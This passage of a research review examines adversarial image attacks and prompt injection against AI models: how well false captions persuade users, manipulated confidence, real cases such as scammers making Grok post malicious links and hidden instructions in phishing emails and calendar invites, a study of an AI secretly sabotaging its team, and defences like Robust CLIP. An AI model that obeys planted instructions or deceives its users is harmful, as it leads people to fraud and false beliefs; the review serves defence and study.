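| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |

On hard questions, participants trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones, by 0.20 points. The results for medicine are worrying for anyone who photographs a pill packet or a rash. The results for politics and history suggest that people might be more skeptical of false news, though the questions came from academic tests, not headlines.

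The most persuasive style combined citations or statistics with a neutral tone. With one such combination, people trusted wrong answers 0.91 points more than right ones. Luck probably inflated this gap, since it was the largest among 126 combinations, which received only about 65 ratings each on average.

The experiment gives little support to the idea that trust swings sharply from task to task. Trust in an answer did not detectably depend on whether the previous one was right, though average trust declined slowly, by about 0.005 points per question. Fan and colleagues also report that trust fell to about 2 after ten "detected" attacks in a row, but they counted any wrong answer rated 3 or lower as detected, so long runs of detected attacks will mostly come from people who give low ratings anyway. The procedure they describe did not tell participants which answers were wrong, whereas someone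 who loses money through a false link eventually finds out.

An image attack might produce similar explanations with little extra work, since the models in the GameStop experiment gave their own reasons for planted claims. But the participants saw no pictures, had nothing at stake, and rated their trust without having to act on it. Three-quarters of the answers they read were wrong. The results are good evidence that a fluent explanation can keep readers who do not know the subject from doubting a wrong answer, but they do not show how many readers would have followed a link.

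Other experiments have measured decisions. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) asked people to predict somebody's income or risk of reoffending, or to judge whether a text was biased or toxic. An AI gave them a prediction, with scores showing how much each detail had contributed to it. Li and Yin first collected responses from 272 people and trained a model to predict how such scores affect decisions. They then used the model to choose false scores that would push new participants towards biased decisions, but left the AI's predictions unchanged.

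The manipulation worked to some extent on all four tasks. With the false scores, participants' decisions treated women and men less equally in the income task, and black and white defendants less equally in the reoffending task. The false scores also had a clear effect for biased texts and a weaker one for toxic texts. Participants rated them about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as genuine scores. Nothing seems to have struck participants as odd, though they might have noticed the manipulation if asked to look for it.

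In *Learning to Lie*, an AI assistant secretly worked against its three human teammates in a trivia game. It learned to predict how their trust in it would change and used those predictions to harm the team's results. That attacker controlled every answer throughout the game, which is far more control than someone has by posting a single picture.

### Whether the model's confidence would warn anyone

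An accurate assistant could still protect its users if it expressed doubt about manipulated images. Researchers measure a model's confidence by using the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer, by using other signals from inside the network, or by asking the model how sure it is. Most users see only the confidence that the model states.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, 2025) compared 80 language models on difficult text questions and found that, even without an attacker, high accuracy did not imply reliable estimates of uncertainty. Hedging phrases in the models' answers indicated uncertainty better than numerical ratings or word probabilities did.

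Word probabilities are an especially poor defence against a targeted attack. The attacker searches for image changes that make the words of a chosen sentence as probable as possible, so when the search succeeds on a model the attacker can access, high probabilities are to be expected.

An attacker can also change a model's confidence without changing its answer. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, altered images by up to 8/255 and kept only those that left the model's full answer the same, character for character. They attacked four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters and tested seven internal measures of confidence on three sets of questions about pictures.

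Each confidence measure's score was the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless measure scores 0.5. On clean images, the typical score was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and the questions. When the attacker knew which answers were correct, and lowered confidence in those while raising it in the wrong ones, the typical score fell to 0.09 or lower, meaning that wrong answers nearly always had higher confidence than correct ones.

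A real attacker might not know which answers are correct, so Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested one who lowered high confidence and raised low confidence. They could test this fairly on only two of the seven measures, whose scores fell to between 0.26 and 0.46. The effect is much smaller, but the scores are still worse than guessing. A fraudster who plants a false answer has an advantage over this attacker, because they know the answer is false and need only raise confidence in it.

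Some systems accept answers above a set confidence level and send the rest to a person. Khanmohammadi and colleagues set up such a filter to let through 10% of wrong answers on clean images. Under attack, it let through up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously stopped. A separate model that checked the answers held up better, but only while the attacker had no access to it.

The experiment needed full access to each model, and its main results do not cover confidence that a model states in words. Because the answers had to stay the same, the experiment also did not test whether one alteration can both cause a new false answer and raise confidence in it.

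Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, studied stated confidence, but in models answering written questions. They made small changes to the wording, such as typos and synonyms, or added strings of words chosen to make the model less sure. These attacks lowered average stated confidence by up to 30% and often also changed the answers. Most of the defences they tried did not help or made things worse.

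Those attacks were designed to lower a model's stated confidence, whereas a fraudster wants a false answer to sound certain. They show that stated confidence is easy to disturb, but not that an attacker can raise it at will. An attacker who can control the model's exact wording could make it say a phrase such as "I am certain". Such control is harder on commercial models, and the evidence there is anecdotal. In the chest X-ray example, GPT-4.1 stated high confidence both before and after the attack.

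### Mistakes that users can see

One reason to doubt the conjecture is that visible mistakes destroy trust. If manipulated images made an assistant say absurd things, people would stop relying on it and later attacks would fail. The speed-dating experiments and research on algorithm aversion partly support this, and Fan and colleagues included this effect in their 2025 model.

Losing a user's trust matters much less to an attacker who needs each person only once. If 1,000 people upload the same manipulated photograph, each brings whatever trust they had built up on clean images. Some may never use the assistant again, but by then the attacker has had 1,000 chances. The later loss of trust hurts the provider and the users who give up a tool that was right 98% of the time. It would hinder the attacker only if the victims warned others or the provider blocked the image. An attacker has more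 reason to be careful when trying to influence the same person repeatedly, or when the planted reply must wait until late in a conversation.

A sighted user may also notice that the caption does not fit the picture and ignore the caption. The closest evidence on this comes from *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023), a study that measured people's reliance on an image-recognition model after they saw adversarial images. The 225 participants sorted photographs of birds into nine types, such as sparrow and gull. For each photograph, they gave their own answer, saw the model's answer, and then made a final choice. The model was 96% accurate on clean images.

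Lu and colleagues attacked five of the first 16 photographs. They picked the five at random for some participants, and for others chose photographs that people were likely to feel sure about, judging by how closely 179 people had agreed in an earlier study. They did not attack the last ten photographs, where the model was always right.

On those ten, participants agreed with the model less often if the earlier attacks had hit birds they were likely to be sure about. The effect was statistically significant but small, accounting for about 2% of the variation between people. A similar difference in self-reported trust and a difference in how often people switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it could both have been chance. It made no detectable difference whether the model's false answer was a random bird or the one it rated least similar. Lu and colleagues suggest that birds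 a model rates as very different may look alike to people.

The experiment had no group without attacks, so we cannot tell how far reliance fell overall. It also made the model wrong on about a third of the first 16 photographs, a far higher rate than one attack in 10,000 images. Still, the direction of the result fits what Fan and colleagues found for easy questions, in that people penalise a mistake more when they know enough to see it.

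Lu and colleagues studied attackers who want to reduce trust, for whom the familiar birds were the best targets. A fraudster would do better to choose pictures that people cannot judge for themselves. The mismatch objection is therefore strong against crude attacks, such as describing a bus as a giraffe or answering a question about a monument with a request to reset a password. It is much weaker against a false name for the monument or a link to a ticket office that a tourist might well expect to exist.

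The evidence on control is difficult to combine with the evidence on reliance. Many of the success rates for chosen captions come from targets paired with pictures at random, such as a caption about baseball players for a picture of monkeys, which most sighted users would reject. The experiments on belief used plausible answers to the question asked, such as a medical one. An attacker needs the model to produce the chosen answer and the user to believe it, so multiplying these two rates would not estimate how often a real attack succeeds. Tests in which the false answer suits the question are more relevant, such as the one where four open models wrongly reported an object as absent from the photograph. A user who can see the object will not believe that answer, but a blind user who asks whether there is a car in the road may have no reason to doubt it.

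## What false captions and malicious links do to users

A false caption can harm users in two ways. They may act on its claim, for example by taking the wrong dose of a medicine or passing on a fake story, or they may follow a link in it to a site that steals from them. Whether they act on the claim depends mostly on whether they believe it, while the link also requires several technical steps to work, any of which can fail.

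### Acting on a false claim

Schlarmann and Hein used "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" as one of their target sentences in 2023. This caption is not very dangerous as health misinformation. It would harm a reader only if they believed that the photograph shows such a person, took one case as evidence that the vaccine is dangerous, and then refused or delayed a vaccination. Most readers will already have an opinion about vaccines, and a sentence about a stranger probably won't change many minds. The caption might do more damage if someone reposted it with the photograph and presented it as an AI system's neutral description.

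A false reading of a medicine label can do harm much more easily, because a blind person who asks how many tablets to take only has to believe the number and swallow that many. The mistake would also be hard to catch, since in the experiment with persuasive explanations, people trusted wrong medical answers at least as much as right ones. But people usually photograph their own medicine, so an attacker has no chance to alter the picture. The attack would need a picture from elsewhere, such as a product photo on a pharmacy's website.

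People who ask an assistant whether a news photograph is genuine already have doubts and want the assistant to settle them. The attacker only has to make the assistant give a short false verdict, which seems to be among the easier outputs to obtain, at least from open models. The attack then succeeds if the user believes the verdict and shares a fake photograph or dismisses a real one. Much of the harm would fall on other people, such as those who see the shared picture or a person the caption wrongly names.

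An attack with no particular target can still make a caption name real people. In one of Schlarmann and Hein's examples, the caption for a picture of Japanese food became "Serena Williams and her husband, Alexis Ohanian, at the inauguration". Users who can see the food wouldn't believe that caption, but a wrong name for a face in a crowd is much harder to check.

Assistants have given false reassurance in a related test. In December 2025, Roy Paz and other researchers at the security company LayerX built a web page whose underlying text was mostly harmless fiction about a video game. A custom font made that text unreadable on screen and displayed a string of apparent gibberish as instructions that would let an attacker control the reader's computer. The researchers asked 11 assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whether the page was safe, and all of them missed the danger.

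This trick shows the user dangerous text that the assistant can't read, whereas a manipulated photograph affects the assistant but looks normal to the user. In both cases, the user asks for a second opinion from an assistant whose input differs from what they see. Paz and his colleagues did not test whether anyone would follow the instructions after hearing that the page was safe. According to Paz, most of the companies they told about the problem replied that it was outside the scope of AI model security because it involved social engineering, which means tricking a person. Microsoft was the only one to address it fully.

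Some websites and phones describe pictures for blind people automatically. This probably makes an attack easier, because the software is likely to use the same prompt every time and the attacker doesn't have to guess a question. A single picture can also give the same false description to every blind person who encounters it. They can be harmed just by believing it and doing what they normally would, such as replying to the post or sharing it. The woman who took Hillary Clinton for a skateboarder said she would probably have shared the picture. That would have caused her mild embarrassment at most, but an attacker could choose something worse, such as an insult.

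The recommendations that Schlarmann and Hein planted in 2026 differ greatly in how much they could harm a user. Someone who buys the Moto G56 gets a real phone and at worst misses out on a better one. Nobody can buy an Apple iCar, so that advice would waste a little time unless a fraudster also set up a site to take deposits for it. Someone who follows the GameStop advice needs savings and a trading account, and ends up with real shares that may rise or fall. The attacker would profit only if they already owned shares and persuaded enough people to buy that the price rose. For the voting advice to work, a voter would have to find the party on the ballot and abandon any existing preference, but they could not take the vote back.

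### How often people accept wrong advice from a chatbot

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on whether users would believe a planted caption. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers had told the chatbot which answer to argue for. Some participants got a chatbot that had always argued for the right answer in earlier conversations, and others got one that had always argued for the wrong answer.

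Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the helpful chatbot persuaded people 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. Jones and colleagues describe the two as equally persuasive in that condition.

These results partly support the 2023 conjecture, because a good record increased reliance when people could see it. But they also suggest that a record matters less than conjectured, since reliance tended to be high from the first conversations and fell only when people learned that the chatbot had been wrong. A newcomer might therefore believe a planted caption as readily as someone who had used the assistant for months. Most people who ask about a photograph never find out whether the answer was right, so their situation is closer to the version without feedback.

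The questions were deliberately hard. In a trial run, students averaged 47%, slightly worse than guessing, so participants often had little reason to defend their first answer. The traveller who cannot name a monument is in much the same position, unlike someone who can see a bus and reads a caption about a giraffe. Jones and colleagues found that when people were already very confident, the chatbot was better at arguing for true claims than false ones.

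Conversations were also much more persuasive than a bare statement of the chatbot's answer. A one-line caption resembles the bare statement, so the 48% figure may be too high for a user who reads the caption and moves on. But a user who questions the caption could start a longer exchange, giving the assistant more chances to persuade them. Jones and colleagues found no advantage for true bare statements over false ones.

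People also seldom notice when an attacker has compromised their assistant. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people tasks such as choosing a job candidate or preparing a medical report. Each person worked with assistants that the researchers had secretly manipulated through documents, stored data or tools. When asked afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual, 8.6% of those who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start answered "yes" or "unsure". Few people clearly noticed anything, though the exact percentage is doubtful because the paper gives the size of this group as both 101 and 183.

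Before the tasks, 75.9% of participants said that they often check an AI system's output. Participants rated the medical task's consequences as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it. However, some of the manipulations were hard to see from the answer alone. In one task, the assistant inflated a transport company's price to make a rival look better, and a participant would have had to look up the price elsewhere to find out.

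Some people may act on advice they don't believe. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) describes an experiment in which 15 people received computer-security advice from a good chatbot and a malicious one, without knowing that either might be compromised. The title appears to quote a participant who relied on the advice without trusting it.

### From a link to a stolen password

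A malicious link works only if the address is exactly right. Bailey and colleagues got an open model to output an exact address 94% of the time at a budget of 4/255, but none of the studies described so far has shown this on a commercial assistant. An attacker could improve the odds by choosing a short address made of common words and registering a few likely misspellings.

Assistants sometimes give wrong addresses even without an attack. Netcraft, which sells protection against phishing (fraudulent messages or sites that trick people into giving away passwords or money), asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to the sites of 50 brands. According to its report, *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, the answers contained 97 different domains (the part of an address that identifies the site's owner). Of these, 64 belonged to the right company, 28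 were unregistered or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated businesses.

Netcraft counted each domain once, no matter how often the models gave it, so its figures do not support its conclusion that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand does not own. The correct domains may have come up much more often than the wrong ones. None of the 33 wrong domains was a phishing site at the time, but a criminal could register the unused ones and wait for visitors, without manipulating any images.

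Next, the interface has to present the address in a form the user can follow. If the app shows it as plain text, the user has to copy it into a browser. If the assistant reads its answer aloud, the user may have to remember the address and type it. An app may also remove the link or hide it behind a button. For example, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above many search results, may show no sources on a phone until the user taps "Show more".

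The user then has to follow the link. The best available figures on how often people do this come from Pew Research Center, which tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that people clicked a source cited in an AI Overview in about 1% of visits to pages that had one, and an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits. On pages without an AI Overview, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

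The researchers collected the search pages in April, after the browsing, and recorded at most three sources per summary. They will have missed some clicks if the sources had changed or if a user opened a fourth one. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) adds that if a page appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, any click on it counted towards the summary, which would overstate the rate. These problems seem unlikely to have made a high rate look like 1%.

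Still, 1% is probably a poor estimate for the traveller's booking link. Many people don't need to open a cited source because they have already read the answer it supports, but a traveller who wants to book has a reason to open a booking page. The Pew data also cover all kinds of searches, including those that the summary answered completely, and the links weren't designed to attract clicks.

It is tempting to compare this 1% with the results of phishing tests, which are mostly higher.

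| What people received | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A search page with an AI Overview | Opening a source cited in the summary | About 1% of visits |
| A search page with an AI Overview | Opening an ordinary search result | 8% of visits |
| AI-written phishing emails, sent to older people | Emails that succeeded | 12 of 268 (4.5%) |
| Phishing simulations in other research | People who fell for the message | About 9% to 20% |

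The email result comes from *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), and the range in the last row comes from earlier work cited in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026). The two rows about search pages can be compared with each other because they describe the same people on the same pages, but they can't be compared with the phishing results. A phishing email is written only to get a click and often invents an urgent reason to click. The recipient didn't ask for it and may be suspicious, whereas an assistant's link answers the user's own question.

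The tests also measure success differently. Some divide successes by the number of emails sent, which counts people who never opened the message. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), a test on 101 people, notes that some of them may not check their email regularly, which would make the true success rate higher. Other studies do not observe clicks. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants chose what they would do with messages they knew were simulated, and the paper notes that choosing to open a link in a survey is not the same as clicking on one.

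Even a click often does the user no harm. The attacker still has to persuade them to enter a password or card number, or to install a program. The browser may block the page, or the user may notice that it looks wrong. A stolen password may be useless if the account also requires a code from the owner's phone. Banks stop some losses when these safeguards fail. A retired physician aged 85, who clicked in the study of older people, said he had nearly lost money in a real phishing scam not long before, but his bank had declined the payment.

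The total harm depends heavily on how many people follow the link. Suppose that 10,000 people upload the same manipulated photograph, 9,000 of them get a working link to the attacker's site, and one in ten of those who open the page types in a password. If 1% follow the link, as in the Pew data, the attacker gets nine passwords. If 20% do, the upper end of the range in the last row of the table, the attacker gets 180. The other numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the click rate for this situation.

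### Harm that has reached real users

The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) traces each step from an assistant's answer to a financial loss, although the case involved a phone number rather than a link. Alex Rivlin, who runs an estate agency in Las Vegas, wanted to book a shuttle to a cruise ship. He couldn't find the cruise company's number in its app, so he searched Google and called a number highlighted in an AI Overview.

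The person who answered knew the shuttle's price and its pickup points in Venice, and had persuasive answers to Rivlin's questions about fees. Rivlin, who described himself as "pretty technologically advanced", agreed to pay $768 and gave his card details. He noticed some oddities, including an unfamiliar company name on the charge, but did not realise he had been tricked until two more charges appeared the next day. He cancelled the card and got the charges reversed.

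The scam relied on text on the web. According to The Washington Post, criminals typically post a phone number on review sites and message boards and claim it belongs to a company's customer service. If they repeat it often enough, search engines and assistants may pick it up. The newspaper found that both Google and ChatGPT gave the same number for other cruise lines.

Rivlin's experience fits the reliance step of the 2023 conjecture fairly well, because he followed a false answer from a service he had reason to trust. But the AI Overview only led him to make the call, and the person on the phone did most of the persuading. An attacker who used a manipulated photograph would need to direct users to a similarly convincing person or website.

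In September 2025, criminals used Grok, the assistant built into the social network X, to spread links that X does not allow in advertisements. The Hacker News' *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections* (2025) describes how they paid to promote video posts and put a malicious address in the small "From:" field under the video, which X apparently did not scan. They then asked Grok in a public reply where the video came from, and Grok answered with the link. Some of these links led to fake security checks and information-stealing software. Guardio, the security company that reported the scheme, found hundreds of accounts doing this, each with hundreds or thousands of similar posts.

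Here, the criminals asked the question themselves, and the intended victims were other people reading the thread. The address was in the post, so Grok did not have to misread anything. Notebookcheck's *Scammers are using X's Grok AI to spread malicious links* gives between 100,000 and more than five million impressions for the promoted posts. An impression means only that a post appeared on someone's screen, not that they read Grok's reply or clicked on the link, and neither article reports how many people clicked.

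Criminals also hide instructions for AI assistants in emails. On 7 October 2026, the security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign that targeted both recipients and any assistant summarising their inboxes. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, the recipient saw what looked like an ordinary work message with a password-protected attachment, while hidden text could make an assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. In another example, an invoice contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority task that changed a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino mentions no victims.

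A similar trick can put a link into an assistant's reply. For *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), researchers sent a user a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. Google's assistant read the title when the user asked about upcoming meetings. When the user then thanked it, the assistant recommended investing in a project on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and supplied a link. The delay resembles that of the GameStop attack, but this was a demonstration and nobody lost money. The researchers argue that people might trust such a link more than one in a text message or email because they trust Google's assistant, though the demonstration did not measure that.

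Netcraft describes two more cases. In one, the search assistant Perplexity was asked for the login page of Wells Fargo, an American bank, and returned a convincing fake hosted on Google's free website service. In the other, a criminal published code that secretly sent users' cryptocurrency payments to the criminal's account, and promoted it with tutorials, forum posts and fake programmer profiles. At least five developers copied the code into their projects, some of which showed signs of having been written with the help of an AI coding tool. Netcraft doesn't say whether anyone typed a password into the fake bank page or how much money the developers lost.

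In all of these incidents, the attackers used text that the system could read rather than altering an image's pixels. Such text is easier to produce than an adversarial image and does not require a copy of the model. A criminal who can get a false phone number into an AI Overview by posting it on review sites has little reason to spend hours adjusting photographs that may not work on a commercial assistant.

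Criminals may have used adversarial images against real users without being detected, because such an attack would be hard to recognise. In these incidents, investigators could read the hidden text in Barracuda's emails and find the address under the videos on X. The victim of an adversarial image would have only an ordinary-looking photograph and a wrong answer. To find the cause, someone would have to keep the exact file and compare it with the original, or notice that the same picture gave other people the same strange answer.

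## Making the model harder to fool

In 2023, Schlarmann and Hein called for countermeasures in every deployed multimodal model. A provider can train the model to give consistent answers when a picture changes slightly, or process each picture before the model receives it. Either approach could stop a planted caption before a user has to judge it.

### Training against the worst change

The most common defence is adversarial training. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) describes the core idea as exposing a model to adversarial examples during training, so that small changes are less likely to fool it, however well an attacker crafts them.

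Training repeats two steps. First, the training program attacks the current version of the model by searching for the change to each training picture that does the most damage within the perturbation budget. It then adjusts the model so that this change does less damage. The adjusted model has different weak points, so the program has to search again. In symbols, the task is

min over *θ* of Σᵢ max over *zᵢ* of *L*(*θ*, *zᵢ*), subject to ‖*zᵢ* − *xᵢ*‖∞ ≤ ε.

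Here *θ* stands for the model's internal settings, *xᵢ* for a training picture, *zᵢ* for its altered version, *L* for the damage and ε for the budget. The program has time for only a short search per picture, often about ten steps, so a model may learn to resist quick attacks but still fail against longer ones or ones with a larger budget.

Training a whole assistant this way from scratch would be very expensive, so researchers often take a finished vision encoder and train it a little more. An early method, TeCoA, used photographs with category labels and penalised the encoder when an altered picture no longer matched its label. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes the result as overfitting, meaning the encoder adapted too closely to its training data. The numbers the encoder produced also became harder for an existing language model to use.

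### A replacement for the encoder

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, avoided labels by using the original encoder as the reference. They measured damage as

*L* = ‖*φ*(*z*) − *φ*₀(*x*)‖²,

the squared distance between the new encoder's numbers for the altered picture, *φ*(*z*), and the original encoder's numbers for the clean one, *φ*₀(*x*). If this distance stays small for every change within the budget, a clean picture gets nearly the same numbers as before, and the language model can use the new encoder without retraining. An altered picture also gets nearly those numbers, so the model should describe it much as it would the clean one. The extra training took about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP.

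The researchers trained one encoder at a budget of 2/255 and another at 4/255, then put each into LLaVA. To test whether an attacker could force a chosen caption, they tried six target sentences, including one with a web address, on 25 photographs each. The attacker had full access to the defended model and ran 10,000 search steps. At 2/255, the attack always succeeded with the original encoder and never with either replacement. The table shows the results at 4/255 and the results of separate attacks that aimed only to make answers wrong.

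| Encoder in LLaVA | Chosen sentence produced | Photo captions (CIDEr), clean | Photo captions, attacked | Questions about photos, clean | Questions about photos, attacked | Questions about writing, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100% | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% | 37.1% |
| Robust CLIP, trained at 2/255 | 2.0% | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% | 31.9% |
| Robust CLIP, trained at 4/255 | 0% | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% | 27.6% |

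Schlarmann and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that stealthy attacks on users are "no longer possible" with their encoder. No successes in 150 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%, and an attacker needs only one picture that works. The table also shows that an attacker could lower the better version's accuracy on questions about photographs from 68.3% to 30.5%. The encoder probably protects users much better against a planted link than against a short false answer to a question such as whether a news photograph is genuine.

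The replacement also worked well against transfer attacks. Once LLaVA had a robust encoder, it captioned altered images computed on models with the original CLIP encoder about as well as it captioned clean photographs. But the test did not cover images computed on the robust encoders, which an attacker could also use because Schlarmann and colleagues have published them.

*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes the loss of clean performance as minimal, which is fair for the 2/255 version on everyday photographs. But the 4/255 version lost about a quarter of its accuracy on questions about writing in images, and it became worse at telling similar things apart. When its encoder had to match pictures to labels by itself, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 63.8% for cars and from 79.2% to 58.1% for flowers. Reading lettering and telling flowers apart both depend on fine detail, and an encoder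 that learns to ignore small changes may lose some of that detail. The model could also get worse at recognising the traveller's little-known monument or reading a medicine label.

However, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports almost no difference on VizWiz, a collection of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. LLaVA scored 43.55% with the original encoder and 43.65% with Robust CLIP. Blind users could still be worse off with Robust CLIP. "Unanswerable" is an accepted answer to many of the questions, so a model that picks up less detail may not lose many points.

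### Larger budgets and later encoders

Robust encoders protect much less well against perturbations larger than those used to train them. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the version of Robust CLIP trained at 2/255 correctly classified 70.6% of clean pictures, 44.6% under attack at 2/255 and 18.6% at 4/255. The delayed GameStop attack used 8/255, and several attacks on commercial assistants used 16/255.

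Malik and colleagues tested attacks that force a chosen caption, allowing larger pixel changes and using 25 photographs and three target sentences, as in *Robust-LLaVA* (2025). Robust CLIP, which they retrained at a higher image resolution, gave partial protection when pixels could change by up to 4/255, but most attacks succeeded at 8/255. They argue that keeping the encoder's outputs close to those of the original CLIP limits its robustness.

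Their alternative was an encoder that other researchers had trained adversarially from the start on a huge collection of web images and captions. They connected it to LLaVA's language model with LLaVA's usual training process. Malik and colleagues report that this suppressed targeted attacks even at 8/255, though they give the success rates only in charts. The next table shows average scores on two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets under the strongest of their attacks meant to cause wrong answers.

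| System | Captions (CIDEr), clean | Captions, attacked at 8/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| Robust CLIP, retrained at 4/255 | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Large-scale robust encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Large-scale robust encoder, plus adversarial training of the language model | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

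The large-scale encoder did better than Robust CLIP both with and without an attack, so making an encoder more robust does not always lower its accuracy on clean images. But its question-answering accuracy still fell by half under attack, and a provider has to retrain the language model to use the encoder.

Adversarial training of the language model helped only when the encoder was already robust. With the original CLIP encoder, it cut the caption score on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8, and scores on attacked images still fell to zero. Malik and colleagues suggest that training on such fragile visual information disrupts the connection between pictures and language. *Double Visual Defense* used adversarial training first on the encoder and then on the combined model.

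Other researchers have kept the simple replacement and tried to improve it. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second training goal, that an altered picture should match its own caption better than the most similar wrong one. Under attack at 4/255, LLaVA's caption score on COCO photographs was 48.1 with this method and 45.2 with Robust CLIP trained on the same pictures. On clean photographs, the new method scored slightly lower, at 105.3 compared with 107.8. The small gain under attack fits the argument that this kind of replacement can improve robustness only so far, though one method cannot prove it.

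A provider also cannot put Robust CLIP into every assistant. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) notes that Qwen3-VL's encoder has a fundamentally different design from the CLIP encoder in LLaVA. The paper adapts its own defence to Qwen3-VL using only 2,000 adversarial images, so a different design may not be a serious obstacle.

*Corrupted but Correct* (2026) concludes that robustness is not mainly a property of the encoder, and questions whether the encoder is the right place to defend. On Qwen2.5-VL, the attack made a three-token target almost certain when the model received the target's earlier tokens, but the model could still write a correct caption on its own. The conclusion seems too general, because changing only the encoder in LLaVA lowered the success rate for chosen captions from 100% to zero. Newer models may behave differently, though, so researchers need to test the captions as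 well as the encoder's numbers.

### Changing the picture before the model receives it

A provider can also alter the uploaded picture instead of the model, to try to disrupt the attacker's changes. Compression discards fine detail, and resizing blends neighbouring pixels. The provider can also add random noise, or use an image generator to redraw the picture without the manipulation, a method researchers call purification. A detector tries to flag manipulated pictures without altering them.

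Simple processing weakens some attacks. Rotating the privacy pictures described earlier, for example, made them less effective. But an attacker who knows that an app halves the size of every picture can search for changes that still work after the resizing. If the processing is random, the attacker can search for changes that work on average across many random versions. A defence that works on images made for an undefended model may therefore fail once attackers prepare for it.

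Malik and colleagues tested added noise against such an attacker, using LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder. The attacker averaged the search over several noisy copies of each picture. The noise still raised LLaVA's scores from almost zero to levels comparable with those of robust models, and it barely affected performance on clean pictures.

They explain this by comparing the encoder's numbers for altered and clean pictures, where a similarity of 1 means the two sets of numbers point in the same direction. Adding noise raised the similarity from 0.53 to 0.71, which suggests that the manipulation depends on an easily disrupted pattern of pixel changes. With their adversarially trained model, the similarity was already about 0.95, so noise had little left to correct.

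But the protection failed against an attacker who had full access and adapted to the whole defence. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend noise only where attackers do not know exactly how the provider processes pictures. This may be true of commercial assistants, since outsiders cannot inspect them. Random noise would also make it harder for attackers to choose which pictures to post, because a picture that worked in a test could fail for the next user.

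Another simple defence, changing the prompt, did worse. Earlier researchers had reported that models became more robust when the prompt warned that the picture might be manipulated or included random text. Malik and colleagues repeated the test with a stronger attack and found only marginal gains for ordinary models. The strength of the attack also affects results for robust encoders. On COCO photographs at 8/255, Robust CLIP's caption score was 48.6 under their simpler attack and 17.9 under the stronger one.

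Another problem with detectors is that attacks are rare, so most warnings can be false. In the earlier example, attackers manipulated one uploaded picture in 10,000. Suppose a detector catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of clean pictures. In a million pictures, it would flag 99 manipulated ones and 9,999 clean ones, so only about one warning in 100 would be correct. The provider could make the detector less sensitive, but it would then miss more attacks. An attacker with a copy of the detector can also search for an image that produces the chosen caption without triggering a warning. The answer-checking model in Khanmohammadi and colleagues' experiment had a similar weakness.

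### What a certificate guarantees

The results so far depend on which attacks the researchers tried, and someone may find a stronger attack. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer, no matter how the attacker searches for one.

Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described in 2019, provides such a guarantee. The system adds random noise to many copies of a picture, answers the question for each copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer appears with a probability of at least *p*, where *p* is more than one half, no change smaller than

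*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can replace it with another. Here *σ* is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the curve below it. The limit *R* applies to the total size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1.

With *σ* = 0.25 and 99% agreement, *R* is about 0.58. Changing all 150,528 values in a small picture by 1/255 gives a total change of √150,528 / 255, or about 1.52, so the certificate does not cover even the smallest budget that Schlarmann and Hein used in 2023. At 8/255, the total is about 12.2.

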